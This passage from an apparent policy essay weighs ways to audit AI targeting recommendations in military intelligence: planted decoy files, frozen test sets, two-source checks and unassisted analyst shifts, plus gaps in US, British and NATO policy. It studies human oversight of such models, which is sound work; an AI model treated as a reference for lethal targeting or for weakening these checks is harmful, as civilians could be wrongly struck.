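Airports test screeners with a method called threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. An intelligence unit could similarly add invented files to the review queue, each describing a civilian but carrying a high score. Wrong recommendations are otherwise rare, so planting them would measure rubber-stamping with less effort. If reviewers approved 30% of 300 planted files, the margin of error would be about 5 points, compared with 16 points for the 30 wrong recommendations that an investigation of 300 real cases might find.

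Hidden cases test the reviewers, so they cannot show how often the model is wrong. They also contain only the kinds of error their designers thought of. Planting too many could make reviewers look better than they are, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did. A force would also need a technical block, outside the reviewers' control, to stop any invented file from leading to a strike on a real person or address.

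A frozen set consists of cases that analysts decided before the model existed, and no model has influenced the answers. Engineers can test every new version on it at almost no cost. If version five does worse than version four, something in the training has probably gone wrong. But the set becomes outdated as people change phones, groups reorganise and commanders issue new rules. A model can keep scoring 90% on cases from 2022 while misjudging people displaced in 2024. The set also preserves the original analysts' mistakes, so a model that wrongly flags ministry clerks would pass if those analysts had done the same.

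A two-source rule, such as the one Unit 8200 reportedly relaxed, is meant to stop individual mistakes before a strike. It gives an error rate only if the force records how often the second source contradicts the first. It does not detect members of an armed group whom the model missed, and it fails when both sources repeat the same rumour. Software can supply some second sources. According to The Straits Times, several targeting experts hope that automated checks against public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab, but public maps do not show who belongs to an armed group.

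Working without the model at set times, such as one shift a week, would help analysts keep their skills and would produce independent labels. Those labels would be of little use for checking the model on hard cases if the unit handled only routine ones on those shifts, so a force could choose the shifts and cases at random. The shifts alone also wouldn't show whether analysts had already lost some of their skill, because there would be nothing to compare their answers with. To provide a comparison, the force could include a few files whose correct answers are known from a roster captured later.

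The organisers of an exercise know who is playing the enemy, so they can check decisions against known answers that war does not provide. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends using military training grounds to gain experience with autonomous systems and systematically analysing each mission afterwards. Such exercises could reveal whether unassisted analysts find errors that assisted analysts miss. They could not show how a model treats real paramedics or displaced families, because the civilians in an exercise behave as its organisers expect.

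### What military policy requires

None of the main published American, British or NATO principles on military AI requires a force to keep making some targeting decisions without the model. The central US text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It calls for realistic testing before a system enters service, data collection afterwards, and monitoring for changes that require further tests. It does not specify who should supply the correct answers for those tests, or whether those people may see the system's output first.

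The directive may not cover a targeting model. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and software that only recommends targets is arguably not a weapon system. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to cue potential targets to an operator. *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still read the directive as covering drones and munitions, and that it should cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That wider definition would still exclude a model whose every recommendation needs approval. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also calls for updated definitions.

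For the systems it covers, the directive requires new testing if the way a system operates changes, for example through machine learning (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It also requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. It doesn't restrict where the labels in those data come from, so approvals could be used as labels.

Its main safety concern, the "unintended engagement", might also not cover a labelling error. The term covers force against people whom commanders or operators did not intend to target. If a model mislabels a civilian as a fighter and a commander approves the strike, then on a literal reading the civilian was the intended target. One could also argue that the commander intended to attack a fighter, and the text does not settle which reading is correct.

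The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September. Oliverio's coverage of a congressional hearing on 16 September still cited the 2023 version, so the Pentagon had apparently not published a new one by then.

The memorandum also requires standard methods for testing AI in national security within 120 days, to be published only "where appropriate". It mentions "labeling systems" once, in a definition of the technology that makes up AI, and does not specify who should do the labelling. It also requires defence and intelligence agencies to set up shared exchanges of data and models. Through these exchanges, a label could reach engineers who know nothing about the unit that made it, which makes a record of where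 it came from more important.

Congress is considering its own rules, and a Senate panel has approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its safety testing with Congress. The bill refers to human judgment but does not specify what that would involve.

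The new targeting doctrine does not fill the gap. The Straits Times reports that it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not contain any. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official replies that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but that would be true even if an officer approved every recommendation within seconds.

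Programmes do not always follow the guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, and officials on four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Some projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of this. The office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and a reserve of independent decisions would need far more staff than that.

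Britain's policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Its principles call for regular reliability checks as systems learn or move to new settings, and in 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued a fuller directive, JSP 936, to help project teams apply them. NATO's 2021 AI strategy sets out six principles, including testing throughout a system's life and clear human responsibility. A reserve of independent decisions would be a natural way to do this testing, but neither set of principles calls for one.

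British targeting practice separates two judgments that a single approval would combine. According to War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether the force should carry it out. That separation would help engineers interpret a refusal, but a model may have selected the file that both advisers receive.

### Can a force do this during a war?

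Commanders under pressure will see 8,600 hours as time taken from the war. B. recalled being shouted at to produce more targets, and a unit in that position would probably reassign the reserve's analysts first. In the same hours, analysts could do 43,000 reviews of 12 minutes each, but forgoing these would matter little if such quick reviews catch almost nothing. Or they could do 1,720 careful reviews of five hours each, which could save people whom the model had wrongly flagged. A force must therefore show that the reserve is a better use of the hours than those careful reviews.

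A force could have analysts independently judge only a sample of cases. If it had marked 37,000 people, as Lavender reportedly did, a sample of 860 would be 2.3% of them. The force would have to hold back strikes on the people in the sample until the analysts had finished, but its operations against everyone else could continue. It could also do much of the work before a war, when there is time to train analysts and estimate how noisy their judgments are.

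Speed remains a problem when conditions change. Forty analysts working eight hours a day would need 27 days for 860 cases, and Israel's reported rules changed faster than that in late 2023. A first batch of 140 would take them four to five days. Its margin of error, 5 points, would be too wide to distinguish 90% precision from 88%, but the batch would very probably reveal a fall to 75%. A force could therefore start with a small batch after each change of rule or threshold, and suspend the model if the result was bad.

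Others object that caution is dangerous. *Defining Autonomy* warns that Russia learns from every engagement involving its autonomous systems, and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Defense Secretary Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned AI. Both arguments concern the speed of adoption, and a force can adopt AI quickly while keeping a reserve of independent decisions. Hegseth's comparison also depends on how often the systems are wrong, which a force cannot measure well without independent decisions.

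Software might provide faster oversight. The commentary in War on the Rocks proposes an AI "red team" that would continuously challenge recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The red team could examine every case, which no reserve can. But if it learned from the same labels or used the same faulty data as the targeting model, it would share some of that model's errors, and a force would need human decisions to find out how many.

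Secrecy is another difficulty, because analysts outside the targeting unit would need access to recordings and informants' reports, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Publishing the results could also help an enemy, for example by revealing that a model misses half of the junior fighters. The force could limit the risk of leaks by using staff who already have clearance, though they would be somewhat less independent. It could limit the risk from publication by giving detailed results only to an inspector or a parliamentary committee.

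Outsiders would then have to trust that the test was fair. An inspector with clearance could check the access logs to see whether an analyst opened the model's output before recording an answer. The force could publish the number of cases, how it drew them and how often analysts disagreed. This would not reveal which signs the model relies on or its threshold.
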